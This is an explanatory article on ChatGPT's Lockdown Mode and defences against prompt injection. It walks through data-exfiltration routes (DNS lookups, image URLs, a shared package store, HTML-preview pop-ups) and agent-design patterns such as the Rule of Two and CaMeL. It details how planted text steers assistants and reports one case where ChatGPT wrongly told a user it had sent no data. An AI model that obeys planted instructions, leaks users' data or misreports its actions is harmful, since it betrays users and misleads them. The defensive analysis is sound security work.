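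OpenAI's help page is now less definite. It says the mode blocks live access and write actions "when those actions conflict with its security protections", but doesn't list which ones do. Someone who depends on a particular connector will have to try it with the mode on.

In the lawyer's case, the synced copy might contain both the opponent's message and the settlement file. The settlement figure would still not leak unless the opponent knew a way to get it out other than through live web pages, outside images or email.

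### What stays on, and what remains possible

Lockdown Mode doesn't change memory, file uploads or conversation sharing. Memory carries information between chats, so the model may still have access to something the user mentioned months ago. Users can also still share conversations with other people, including by mistake.

ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode also doesn't affect whether OpenAI may use conversations to train its models. Users control that separately, in their data settings. Advanced Account Security, OpenAI's other opt-in protection, does stop training, so a journalist who turns on only Lockdown Mode could wrongly assume that it also keeps confidential conversations out of training.

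Lockdown Mode also doesn't cover Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex keeps whatever network access its user has given it under separate settings, which include an allow-list of websites. A software company could therefore have the mode on in ChatGPT while Codex, working on the company's source code, remains connected to the internet.

OpenAI acknowledges that planted text can still reach ChatGPT in Lockdown Mode through a cached web page or an uploaded file and make its answers wrong.

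OpenAI doesn't rule out leaks either. It says they could come through unforeseen combinations of features, connectors that remain enabled, or techniques that nobody has discovered yet. Undiscovered techniques are a practical concern, since *ChatGPT Locked the Doors and Left a Window Open* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a leak through a convenience feature that the mode's restrictions didn't mention.

### Enforcement outside the model

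ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode is a deterministic control, meaning that the account or chat setting determines which tools ChatGPT can use. Willison considers it crucial that no AI system decides whether the restrictions apply, because a sufficiently devious attack could subvert that system too.

The protection still depends on OpenAI having implemented the rules correctly. Outsiders can't inspect the software, which runs on OpenAI's servers, so they have to rely on the company's description and on tests by researchers who try to get data out.

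Lockdown Mode adds to protections that every ChatGPT user already has. OpenAI runs code in an isolated environment, checks for attempts to leak data through web addresses and monitors for abuse. If an attacker finds a channel that the mode doesn't cover, only these protections apply.

Users with a personal or self-serve Business account can turn on Lockdown Mode in the security settings and then turn it off for a single chat. On the web, turning it off takes two clicks on a label beside the message box. Users can turn it back on from the chat's menu.

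The exception lets someone who needs one live web page avoid switching off protection for the whole account and having to remember to restore it. But it also gives an attacker a chance to persuade the user to turn the mode off. Planted text can't change the setting itself, but it can influence an answer, and ChatGPT might then tell the user that the task will work only with the mode off. Android's Advanced Protection Mode avoids this problem by not allowing partial exceptions.

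Turning off the mode for one chat may also expose data outside that chat. If the account has a live connection to a mailbox, ChatGPT can presumably search the whole mailbox from the unprotected chat. Turning the mode off is safest in a new chat about something public, with no connectors in use.

### How an organisation assigns the mode

In a *managed workspace*, which an organisation runs for its members, the organisation assigns the mode through roles. A role is a set of permissions that applies to a person or group. According to OpenAI's *Managing feature access with role-based access control in ChatGPT*, only workspace owners can create and assign roles. Lower-ranking administrators may be able to edit existing ones.

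An ordinary role can grant a feature, deny it or leave it at the workspace's default. A member who holds several roles gets the feature if any one of them allows it. For example, if a newspaper denies web search in its role for interns but grants it in its role for the sports desk, an intern on the sports desk can search the web.

Under that rule, an investigative reporter in a hardened mode might lose protection by joining a group with generous permissions. OpenAI therefore evaluates Lockdown Mode roles separately, and their restrictions override any permissions an ordinary role grants. If the reporter holds a Lockdown Mode role and then joins the sports desk, live web search remains off. To restore it, an owner has to remove the reporter, or the reporter's group, from the Lockdown Mode role.

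A user can still lose Lockdown Mode by accident. Some workspaces use *dynamic groups*, whose membership changes automatically, and a person who leaves one loses any role that came with it. If the newspaper assigns the Lockdown Mode role to a dynamic group for its investigations team, a reporter who moves to another desk could lose the mode while still holding the same sources' names. Assigning the role directly to the reporter, where the workspace allows it, prevents this.

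Owners can also let a group's manager edit some of the settings in that group's roles. This is convenient in a large organisation, but if several groups share a role, one manager's change affects all of them. That is a good reason to create a separate role for high-risk staff.

### Which connectors an administrator can safely allow

Managed workspaces differ most from personal accounts in their handling of connectors. OpenAI doesn't automatically block all connectors for members with a Lockdown Mode role, because some organisations depend on them for essential work. Administrators choose which connectors those members can use and what actions each one can perform, so the protection ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode provides can vary greatly between companies.

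To help administrators choose, OpenAI sorts connector access into two risk levels. It advises against high-risk access and recommends caution with medium-risk access.

| Type of access | OpenAI's rating | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Reading from or writing to an untrusted app | High | The app's operator may misuse what it receives |
| Writing to a trusted app where outsiders may see the result | High | An attacker may read what ChatGPT writes |
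| Writing to a trusted app where only trusted people see the result | Medium | The audience may be wider than the administrator believes |
| Reading from a trusted app | Medium | ChatGPT gains access to data worth stealing |
| Searching an index that administrators manage | Medium | The index may contain sensitive information |

There is no low risk level, because even searching an index, which needs fewer live requests to other services, can expose sensitive material to a model that may be following someone else's instructions.

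Reading a calendar is a medium-risk action if the organisation trusts the calendar service. It leaves nothing behind for an attacker to read, but a dissident's calendar shows where they will be and whom they are meeting. Calendars also often accept invitations from strangers, which can contain planted text. A calendar can therefore supply two elements of the lethal trifecta, private data and untrusted content, so reading it is reasonably safe only as long as ChatGPT cannot send the information out.

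OpenAI would rate posting in a shared workplace chat channel as medium if only the lawyer's colleagues can read the channel, and as high if clients, contractors or guests can read it too or if the administrator isn't sure who can. The rating may also change after the administrator has approved the action. For example, a colleague might invite an outside expert into the channel for one case, and that person could then read whatever ChatGPT posts there. An administrator who allows posting therefore has to keep checking who is in the channel.

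OpenAI advises against letting ChatGPT write to an untrusted app, because the app's operator receives whatever ChatGPT writes and could be an attacker. Reading from such an app is in the same category. To search an app, ChatGPT has to send it a query, and planted text could make the model include private data in that query. Allowing only reads therefore protects the user only if the app is trustworthy.

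OpenAI's levels are a sensible guide to individual actions, but data thefts usually combine several. An administrator might judge it acceptable to let ChatGPT read the calendar, and separately acceptable to let it post in a channel that one outsider can see. With both permissions in place, an attacker could use planted text to make ChatGPT send the calendar's contents to the outsider. It is safer to check whether all the permissions in a role, taken together, could let private data get from any readable source to any place an outsider can read.

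### Elevated Risk labels

Alongside Lockdown Mode, OpenAI introduced a standard "Elevated Risk" label for a few existing features in ChatGPT, Codex and Atlas, the company's web browser. In Codex, for example, the label appears on the screen where developers can give the agent internet access. The text beside it explains what will change, what the dangers are and when such access is appropriate.

The label informs people but doesn't restrict anything. Everyone who opens the setting sees it, including high-risk users who have never heard of ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode. Its value depends on whether they read it and can judge their own risk from a general description.

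OpenAI says it will remove the label from a feature once it determines that security advances have "sufficiently mitigated those risks for general use". The announcement gives no date and no test that a feature must pass. A risk that is acceptable for general use may still be too high for a dissident, so the label's removal alone isn't enough reason for a high-risk user to turn the feature on.

### Separate controls at Google and Anthropic

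Neither Google's Gemini nor Anthropic's Claude appears to have a comparable single switch. Both have many of the components, but users and administrators have to find and combine them.

Google relies heavily on detection in Gemini. When Gemini summarises a mailbox and finds a message that seems to contain malicious instructions, Google excludes the message and tells the user that something was left out for security reasons. Users don't have to choose a special mode, and they keep all the usual features. The defence is probabilistic, however. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that prompt injection "is not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on."

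GameBusiness.jp's *GmailやDriveを操作するAIは「専用の入り口」経由が必須に* (2026) reports that Google will require AI agents that work with its customers' mail and files to go through a dedicated gateway, which applies the organisation's permissions and its rules against data loss. A person must confirm before an agent sends an email or changes who can see a file. The requirement is due in February 2027. Confirmation guards two important ways data can leave, but it depends on the person paying attention each time, whereas ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode blocks such actions on personal accounts.

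Anthropic's nearest equivalent is a switch for network access in the isolated environment where Claude runs code and creates files. Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude* describes four settings for organisations:

- no internet access at all
- access only to approved sources of software packages
- access to those sources and to websites that the organisation has chosen
- access to almost the whole internet

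With network access off, Claude can still build a spreadsheet or analyse a file using the software already installed, but its code can't send the results anywhere. Anthropic's instructions give the default for Team plans as off in one place and as limited to package sources in another, so owners of those accounts need to check the setting.

An owner who turns off Claude's network access doesn't turn off its connectors. Anthropic warns that data can still travel through any connector that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI systems to other services.

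Organisations on Anthropic's Enterprise plan have more controls. Anthropic's *Release notes* describe one, added in May 2026, that sets which connectors each role may use and which tools within them. Another, from December 2025, limits the websites that Claude's Chrome extension may visit. As with OpenAI's Lockdown Mode roles, restrictions take priority when Enterprise settings conflict, according to Anthropic's *Manage custom roles on Enterprise plans*.

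Two newer Enterprise features control what Claude receives. Anthropic's *Inference hooks* (2026) describes a system that sends each prompt and tool response to a server the customer controls, which allows or blocks it before it reaches Claude. A law firm could use this to keep a settlement file from reaching the model. The control's reliability depends on the rules the firm writes.

The other feature uses the confidentiality labels that many organisations attach to their Microsoft documents. Since December 2, 2026, Enterprise owners have been able to stop Claude from reading files and emails with particular labels through its Microsoft 365 connector and Office add-ins. Anthropic's *Block files and email by sensitivity label, now generally available* calls this a "best-effort filter" and warns that it doesn't cover every file. The filter is off by default and can't protect confidential documents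 that nobody has labelled.

A well-staffed security team could combine these controls into something close to a hardened mode and tailor it to the organisation's work more precisely than OpenAI's bundle allows. A freelance journalist with a personal Claude account has fewer options. They can turn off network access for code and disconnect each connector by hand, but they have to know that both steps are necessary.

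## Closing the routes by which data can leave

Data can leave through an obvious channel, such as an email the assistant sends, or as a side effect of an ordinary function, such as showing a picture. In 2026 researchers published four ways to get private data out of ChatGPT despite its safeguards, and demonstrated one of them against Lockdown Mode.

### Web requests and cached browsing

The agent in the lawyer's case wrote passages from the settlement file into a web address. One fix is to let the agent open only pages whose addresses existed before the conversation began. It then can't write stolen data into an address, but it can still leak some through its choice of which pages to open.

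Suppose the opponent runs a website with 1,024 ordinary pages, all of which the agent may open. The planted text assigns a meaning to each page and tells the agent to open the one that matches the secret. The opponent reads the server's log to see which page the agent chose. A choice among $N$ pages carries $\log_2 N$ bits of information, so here one fetch carries

$$\log_2 1{,}024 = 10 \text{ bits},$$

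and $k$ fetches in a known order carry $10k$ bits. A six-digit login code has a million possible values, which takes just under 20 bits. Two fetches are enough, because they can form $1{,}024^2 = 1{,}048{,}576$ different sequences. The settlement figure may be easier still. If it is below $10 million and the opponent only needs it to the nearest $10,000, there are about a thousand possible values, and a single fetch gives it away.

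Restricting an agent to existing addresses protects short secrets badly but whole documents fairly well. Ten pages of text contain roughly 20,000 characters, or 160,000 bits at eight bits each. At ten bits per fetch, an attacker would need 16,000 fetches to steal them. Compression would reduce that number several-fold, but an ordinary limit on the number of requests would still stop the theft.

Cached browsing solves this by hiding the agent's choice of page from the attacker. The agent can still pick any of the 1,024 pages, but it gets a stored copy, and only a log inside OpenAI's network records the choice. The protection would fail if the system went to the live site whenever a copy was missing, or if a stored page made the user's browser load a picture from the original server. A subtler leak could occur if users' requests determined when the cache refreshed a page, since the site's owner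 would see the refresh. OpenAI says that no live requests leave its controlled network in Lockdown Mode, which rules out the simplest of these failures, but its description doesn't cover how it schedules cache updates.

Cached pages can be out of date, and a shared cache can't hold pages that a site builds for each visitor, such as an airline's seat map or search results from a court's case database.

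### Images and links in a reply

A model can include formatting in its reply that tells the app to show an image from a given address. Expert Insights' *ChatGPT Can Be Tricked Into Delivering Phishing Links From Any Web Page* notes that the ChatGPT app fetches such images automatically. If planted text gets the model to put a secret into the image's address, the app sends the secret out as soon as the reply appears. The request comes from the app on the user's device, so a cache for the model's browsing doesn't prevent it.

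The reliable control is for the app not to load outside images at all, as in ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode. The user gives up product photographs, maps and charts from the web. Loading the images through the vendor's own servers instead would hide the user's network address, but the attacker would still receive the request and any data in it.

A link can carry data in the same way, but only if somebody clicks it. People do click, especially if the link seems to come from the assistant. The security firm Permiso planted text in the description of a software project on GitHub and asked ChatGPT to summarise the page. ChatGPT gave a real summary, then added a fake account-security notice that presented the attacker's link as OpenAI's own. In another version, the reply contained a QR code. Expert Insights explains that scanning the code moves the victim to a phone, away from the link previews, blocklists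 and password managers that might have exposed the fraud.

Permiso used the links for phishing, but the model could also have put private data in their URLs. OpenAI's list of Lockdown Mode restrictions includes images but not links. Apple's Lockdown Mode makes links in messages unclickable. Doing the same in ChatGPT would make it harder to check the sources behind an answer, and many of the journalists OpenAI's mode is for would probably decide the extra protection wasn't worth the inconvenience.

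### Code with network access, and the weakness of allow-lists

Code that an agent writes and runs can open network connections by itself. It can also scramble or split up data before sending it, so a filter that searches outgoing traffic for the settlement figure won't find it. Turning off network access closes this channel, but the agent then can't install software packages, look up documentation or collect live data, which is a serious loss for programmers.

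An allow-list is the usual compromise, and Codex has one. The settings screen in OpenAI's February announcement has a switch for internet access, a list of permitted domains, a field for adding more, and a choice of permitted *HTTP methods*, or types of request. A GET request retrieves something from a server, while a POST request submits something to it, such as a completed form or a file. Permitting only GET prevents ordinary uploads, but data can still leave in the address of a GET request, which has room for a password or a few paragraphs.

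The domain list is meant to prevent this by allowing requests only to trusted sites. It works if the attacker can't read what those sites receive. But many trusted domains belong to companies that rent out space to the public, so an attacker could rent space on one and read the data sent there.

A 2025 case shows how a safeguard based on safe domains can fail. ChatGPT's safeguard, called url_safe, let it open pages on certain domains even when the conversation contained untrusted text. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*, by a security researcher who had been reporting gaps in the safeguard since October 2024, lists what an attacker needs: a domain that counts as safe, a way to send data to it with a GET request, and a way to see what the site received. Microsoft's domain windows.net, which it uses for cloud storage, met all three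 conditions. Anyone can open a storage account there and inspect its log files. ChatGPT checked that the request was going to Microsoft's domain, but not whose account would record it.

An administrator can avoid this mistake by permitting only the organisation's own storage account and blocking the rest of windows.net. That takes more work, and the list must be updated whenever a project needs another source. The mistake is harder to avoid with the sites programmers use most, because public code hosts and package libraries exist to accept contributions from strangers. Allowing only GET requests helps, since publishing normally requires another method. Even then, a public download counter could leak data as the server log did in the 1,024-page example, though the signal would be weaker and noisier.

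### Writing through connectors

An agent with permission to write to other services can leak data without any trick involving web addresses. It can email the attacker, add them to a calendar event, or post a comment where they will see it. It can also leak a document without sending anything, by moving it into a folder that an outsider can already open.

Blocking all writes closes these routes, but the user must then handle every reply. A less drastic control is an allow-list of recipients, enforced outside the model, so that the lawyer's assistant could write only to colleagues. This fails if the attacker controls a colleague's account or if a colleague forwards mail automatically.

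Shared spaces need particular care because an attacker can use them both to send instructions to the assistant and to collect stolen data. Radware's *ZombieAgent* points out that anything ChatGPT can read through a connector, including tickets, code repositories and shared folders, could hold an attacker's instructions. If the lawyer and the opponent share a folder for exchanging evidence, the opponent can plant instructions in it and later collect the stolen file there. Allowing the assistant to read that folder but not write to it prevents it from putting the file there.

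### February 2026: lookups that left the code environment

Before software can connect to a named site, it has to look up the site's IP address in the domain name system (DNS). If the nearest DNS server doesn't have the address, it forwards the query until it reaches a server run by the domain's owner. The owner sees the full name in the query, including anything the sender has added in front of the domain. An attacker who owns a domain can therefore receive data this way even if the software never connects to it.

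ChatGPT runs data-analysis code in an isolated environment that OpenAI had described as unable to make direct outbound requests. *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026), from the security company Check Point, found that the environment blocked ordinary connections but allowed DNS lookups, which it used in normal operation. The researchers encoded parts of conversations in the names being looked up. They also hid commands in the responses, which let them operate the environment remotely without anything appearing in the chat.

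Each domain lookup can carry much more data than a choice among web pages. A domain name can be up to 253 characters long. If 200 of those characters carry stolen data at five bits each, one lookup carries 1,000 bits. The ten-page document that needed 16,000 fetches would then need only 160 lookups.

The victim had to paste in a malicious prompt or use a malicious *custom GPT*. The prompt might be advertised as a productivity trick or a way to unlock paid features. A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that someone has configured and shared. In one demonstration, a custom GPT posed as a personal doctor. A user uploaded laboratory results, and the attacker's server received the patient's name and the model's medical assessment. When asked whether it had sent the data anywhere, ChatGPT said it had not.

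According to Check Point Research, the model gave that answer because it assumed that the environment couldn't send data out, so it didn't recognise the lookups as a transfer that needed the user's approval. The gap in this deterministic control also weakened a probabilistic one, because the model relied on the boundary.

OpenAI had already found the problem itself and finished fixing it on February 20. Check Point published its findings on March 30 and saw no indication that anyone had exploited the flaw. Lockdown Mode had launched a week before the fix, and its listed restrictions don't cover lookups from the code environment, so its first users may have been exposed. Check Point does not report testing the flaw with the mode on.

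To keep data from leaving through DNS lookups, a hardened mode can refuse lookups for any name outside a short internal list. This removes almost no functionality in an environment without internet access, since code there has little use for the IP address of a site it can't reach.

### September 2026: a package store that every account could write to

Code running in a *container* (an isolated environment for one user's code) still needs software packages. OpenAI supplied them from an internal store so that containers didn't have to connect to the internet. Containers belonging to different accounts couldn't communicate directly, but they could all reach the store.

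TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* describes how an attacker could use the store to steal a victim's data. Containers could attach notes to items in the store, and any container could read another's notes. An attacker could leave instructions there, then send the victim a prompt or shared conversation that directed ChatGPT to check the store. ChatGPT would carry out the instructions, leave the results there and answer the victim's question as usual. In the demonstration, it took email data from the victim's connected Gmail account and delivered it to the attacker's session in a single turn. Check Point Research published the findings on September 8, and OpenAI has closed this route.

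The boundary between accounts failed. The attacker read the data in another ChatGPT session, so none of it had to travel from OpenAI's network to a server the attacker ran. Even a perfect block on internet traffic from the containers would have made no difference. The store needed to be read-only for containers or separate for each account, and few users would have noticed either change.

Lockdown Mode might have limited the damage on a personal account by cutting the live link to Gmail. But the published restrictions don't mention the package store, so the contents of the conversation may still have been at risk.

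### October 2026: a shared link that ran code as the victim

In February 2026, ChatGPT gained an *HTML preview*, which turns web code in a conversation into a working page inside the chat. A stranger may have written that code, so OpenAI runs it in a *sandbox*, a frame that the browser isolates from the user's signed-in ChatGPT page. Two separate flaws in the preview became known within eight days of each other.

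*Do the Math* (Goyal, 2026) describes a flaw in ChatGPT that the security firm Parameter Labs found. An attacker could prepare a conversation, publish it with ChatGPT's ordinary sharing feature and send someone the link. Opening the link could run the attacker's code in that person's signed-in session. The code could then list the person's conversations, read one they had never shared and send its contents to an outside server.

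The sandbox kept the preview from accessing the main page directly, but the preview reached it through an interactive graph in the same shared conversation. The graph had loaded a mathematics library into the main page, and that library accepted messages without checking who had sent them. The preview could therefore send it a message that made the main page create a new frame with no sandbox.

The attackers also had to get past an allow-list of sites from which ChatGPT's page would load scripts, which included YouTube. One of YouTube's services repeated part of each request in its response, in a form that browsers would run as code, so the attackers could have YouTube deliver their own script. Here a trusted domain supplied an attacker's code, rather than receiving stolen data as in the windows.net case. Willison (2026), in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, adds that the stolen data then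 left through an image reference.

In the most stable version, the victim had to click a Preview button once. In another version, the preview opened by itself, which Goyal reproduced three times in a separate account. OpenAI rated the report P1, fixed the flaw on October 26 and paid $5,000, which Willison thought "a bit cheap" for something so serious. Parameter Labs published on October 28.

This attack didn't depend on prompt injection, because the attacker had prepared the conversation in advance and didn't need the victim's assistant to follow any instructions. Lockdown Mode's published restrictions mainly limit what ChatGPT and its tools can do, and none is aimed at a hostile script already running in the user's signed-in page.

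### November 2026: the pop-up that got around Lockdown Mode

Opening a new window normally means requesting a web address, so a pop-up can send data out just as a page fetch can. Because OpenAI had foreseen this, ChatGPT intercepted any attempt by code in the HTML preview to open a window or load something from outside, and asked the user to approve it.

Check Point Research found a way around the interception and disclosed it on November 5. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) quotes the company's head of research, Eli Smadja, on the cause. ChatGPT had replaced the browser's usual function for opening windows with one that asked for approval. But the sandbox's permissions still allowed pop-ups and let them escape the sandbox. Code that created another frame inside the preview could use that frame's unmodified function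 to open a window. Neither the sandbox nor Lockdown Mode restricted that window.

Reports of this flaw often mix what the researchers demonstrated with what they considered possible. The table separates the two.

| Outcome | Status | What the victim had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Chat messages leak silently from the ChatGPT Classic desktop app | Demonstrated | Talk to a malicious custom GPT |
| A fake "ChatGPT update" delivers malware | Demonstrated | Click a link in the desktop app, or click inside the preview in a browser |
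| The app signs the user out and a fake login page collects the password | Demonstrated | Type in the password |
| Whole chat histories and uploaded files leak | Described as possible | Not shown |
| Data leaks without a click in other versions of ChatGPT | Asserted in a Check Point blog post | Its technical report describes a click in browsers |

*ChatGPT Locked the Doors and Left a Window Open* points out both discrepancies. Two other accounts are less careful. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* has "entire chat history" in its headline. Duggan (2026), who had read Check Point's report but not seen its videos, also writes in *Check Point Bypassed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode With a Popup* that a malicious GPT could send the whole history. Antipov (2026), in *У ChatGPT нашли выход из режима изоляции*, describes the demonstration as sending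 messages from the conversation, which supports the narrower reading.

Lockdown Mode is meant to stop data from leaving a conversation without the user's knowledge, but it failed to do so in one official app. According to The Hacker News, the flaw isn't specific to that app, though browsers normally block pop-ups that aren't triggered by a click.

OpenAI told the researchers on September 18 that it had removed both pop-up permissions from the preview's outer frame, and Check Point confirmed that the technique no longer worked. Previewed pages can no longer open new windows, which matters to few people other than those testing a page with a pop-up login. Nobody has reported a real attack. It is not publicly known when the permissions first appeared, but the preview dates from February, so the gap was open for about seven months at most.

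Users could have avoided the silent leak by not opening custom GPTs from strangers, as Duggan advises. Duggan also recommends not treating a shared ChatGPT conversation as a safe document, since it can contain a working web page. The October flaw is a good reason to follow this advice too.

### Blocking named exits or refusing all traffic

In *ChatGPT Locked the Doors and Left a Window Open*, Brinsa argues that in each of these failures, data left by a route that OpenAI had overlooked. OpenAI had blocked web connections from the code environment but not DNS lookups, and network access from Canvas but not the preview's pop-ups.

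The alternative, which security engineers call *default deny*, is to block all outbound traffic at one enforced point except what the product needs. Designers then don't have to foresee every route by which data could leave, but this would not have stopped all four attacks.

Refusing connections would have stopped the February attack, provided the refusal also covered lookups. For the September attack, the result depends on where the refusal is enforced. A gate around OpenAI's whole network would have been useless, because the data moved between two accounts inside that network. A gate around each container would have been in the right place, but the containers needed packages, so it would have had to let them reach the package store. To prevent the leak, it would also have had to allow downloads from the store while blocking the notes.

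The other two attacks sent data from the victim's own computer, where no gate on OpenAI's servers could intercept it. An employer could have set a firewall rule that let the ChatGPT desktop app connect only to OpenAI, which would probably have blocked the pop-up's request. The same rule wouldn't work for a general web browser, because people need it to reach other sites. Even the app might still leak data under this rule, because OpenAI's own domain has the same weakness as windows.net. Anyone can open a ChatGPT account and store text in it, so code running in a victim's session could, in principle, send stolen text to an attacker's account.

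The pop-up flaw is still a good argument for default deny. A browser's sandbox for frames already denies by default, blocking pop-ups unless the developer adds a permission. OpenAI had added two such permissions and relied on a script to catch the windows they allowed. It fixed the flaw by deleting the permissions, so that the browser itself blocked pop-ups.

Vendors have several reasons for not blocking all outbound requests. A product like ChatGPT has no single point that all its traffic passes through, because parts of it run on the vendor's servers, in containers, in web browsers, in desktop apps and in other companies' connected services. Browsers also enforce their own rules, which a vendor can use but not change. In addition, a gate can check a request's destination far more easily than its meaning. An encoded settlement figure looks like any other string of characters, so data could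 still leak through any permitted destination.

An assistant needs access to many destinations to fetch packages, search mail and open sources. Each one is an exception to the network block, and each supports a feature that customers pay for. Only disconnecting the machine from the network avoids exceptions altogether, and that removes far more features than Lockdown Mode does.

A list of named exits goes out of date as new features are added. OpenAI introduced the HTML preview in the same month as Lockdown Mode, but the mode's list of restrictions doesn't include it. With such a list, a new feature works in the hardened mode until somebody recognises it as a risk, whereas default deny keeps it off until somebody has reviewed it. A vendor would be reluctant to impose default deny on everyone, because customers would see new features that didn't work. People who have turned on a hardened mode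 have already accepted missing features, so OpenAI could apply the rule to them alone. It could do so without a single gate for all traffic, by switching off in Lockdown Mode any new feature that runs code or loads outside content until its engineers had checked how data could leave through it.

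## Limiting what the agent may read, remember and do

Even if a hardened mode blocked every way for data to leave, the lawyer's opponent could still damage the case by planting instructions in the assistant's mail.

### Harm without theft

The simplest attack makes the assistant's answer wrong. Text that an opponent hides in a letter might lead the assistant to tell a lawyer that a filing deadline is a week later than it is. No data has to leave the firm, because the opponent wants to mislead the lawyer.

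An assistant that can change things gives an attacker more options. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an attacker may have the assistant hide information from the user, for example by deleting an urgent email or moving it to a folder the user seldom opens. Planted text could also make the assistant write to a colleague in the user's name, asking them to ignore a security alert. If the assistant is booking a hotel, the hotel's description could contain an instruction to reserve an expensive suite instead of the simple room the user asked for.

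An outbound block doesn't stop these attacks because it checks where data goes, and the destinations are legitimate. The false deadline goes to the lawyer, the deletion to the firm's own mail server, and the booking to a travel site the user chose. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode prevents some of these actions by limiting agent mode and connectors, but it doesn't prevent false answers. It also doesn't restrict the assistant's memory, where an attacker can use planted text to store a false statement that affects conversations weeks later.

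### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers developers a quick test for a risky design. Until somebody can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta advises, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally

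A new session starts with a fresh *context window*, the text the model processes as it works. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta says the agent should not work on its own, and a person or an equally reliable check should approve its actions.

The rule builds on the lethal trifecta, but its third property is broader because "change state" covers actions that don't send data to an attacker, such as deleting a file or paying a bill.

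Developers can choose which property to give up: processing untrusted input (A), access to sensitive systems or private data (B), or the ability to change things or communicate externally (C). The travel assistant in Meta's example searches the web and holds the user's personal details, so it has A and B. To limit C, it asks before booking or paying, and it opens only web addresses from trusted sources, never ones it put together itself. A research assistant that fills in forms on arbitrary websites has A and C, so it runs in a browser without the user's logins. A coding agent with access to a company's live systems has B and C, so its developers filter what it reads according to who wrote it.

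An agent can also switch from one pair to another mid-session, if it does so in the right order. The lawyer's assistant could research an expert witness on the open web, lose its ability to communicate, and only then open the case file. It must not get that ability back until a new session begins, since the model may have read planted instructions during the research.

An agent with only two of the properties can still do serious harm. For example, an agent that moderates comments on a dissident group's website reads what strangers write (A) and can remove pages (C), but has no private data. A planted comment could make it delete the group's archive of witness statements. Counting the website as a "sensitive system" would give the agent all three properties. That is the safer reading of the rule, but it only protects things that somebody has already recognised as sensitive.

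The false deadline needs only A and B. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover misinformation in an agent's response, and counts such misinformation among the less serious results of prompt injection. That is probably right for a shopper, but a journalist who asks whether a source's story checks out before travelling to meet them could be harmed more by a wrong answer than by a leaked email.

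### Fixing the plan before the agent reads

Developers can use the Rule of Two to identify dangerous combinations, but it offers little guidance on how to build a useful agent within the limits. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs for doing this. All follow the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful consequences.

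| Design | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed menu of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it is in the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads any outside data | Change the content of an approved action |
| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and returns only a tightly limited answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about its own document |
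| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text and has no tools | Distort whatever the second model writes |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program, which then runs on the untrusted data | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt once it has turned the prompt into a query | Influence the query itself |

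Suppose a user asks an assistant to send the day's schedule to their boss. With a fixed plan, the assistant commits to reading the calendar and then sending one email to the boss's address. An instruction hidden in a calendar invitation can't add a recipient or a further step, though it can change what the email says.

A fixed plan protects less when the approved tools are powerful. An assistant that tidies a computer might commit to using only two commands, one that finds files and one that moves them. Planted text could still make it find confidential files and move them to a public network drive. The map-reduce design reduces this risk by having a separate copy of the model look at each file and answer only whether it belongs in, say, the tax folder. At worst, a malicious file would end up in the wrong folder.

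For email and calendars, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect these designs to remove little functionality, since the choice of actions should seldom depend on what a message says. The main feature lost is delegation by email. A lawyer who forwards a client's message and writes "please do what she asks" wants the assistant to take instructions from the message, which a fixed plan rules out. Coding agents lose more functionality. In the safest version, the agent never sees outside documentation, only a strictly formatted list of functions with names limited to, for instance, 30 characters.

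### How CaMeL works and what it costs

CaMeL (short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning"), which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is the best-known code-then-execute system. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes its parts clearly. Suppose the lawyer asks CaMeL to send a colleague, Maria, the hearing date from the court's latest email.

1. A planning model receives the lawyer's request and descriptions of the available tools, but no outside data. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the date and sends it to Maria.
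2. An *interpreter*, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It fetches the email without showing it to the planning model.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the date.
4. The interpreter stores the date with tags that record where it came from and who may read it. Anything the program derives from the date carries the tags along.
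5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a security policy that checks the tool, the data going into it and the tags, and then allows or refuses the call.

Hidden text in the court's email reaches only the quarantined model, so it can't add a step to the program, but it could still corrupt a value that the program uses. If the lawyer had asked the assistant to send the settlement file to the address given in the email, hidden text could have supplied the opponent's address. The tags are meant for this case. They list who may read private data, and a policy can block the assistant from sending it to anyone else. Neither protection would stop the assistant from sending Maria a false hearing date.

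CaMeL's policies are also limited because they check one tool call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that wants its agent to resolve or escalate every incident before it finishes. A check on a single call can't naturally express this requirement. Their extension checks the entire program before anything runs and returns a faulty plan to the planning model for repair. It treats loops cautiously, so it may also reject some safe plans.

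These limits reduce *utility*, the share of legitimate tasks that a system completes. Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *RATION*, ran CaMeL with GPT-4.1 on AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks and planted attacks. Attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time, against 62.5% with no defence. But CaMeL completed only 42.5% of the ordinary tasks, about half the unprotected agent's 86.0%. On AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks require the agent to change its plan as it learns more, CaMeL completed none, while the unprotected agent completed 68.3%. This fits CaMeL's design, which settles the plan before reading anything.

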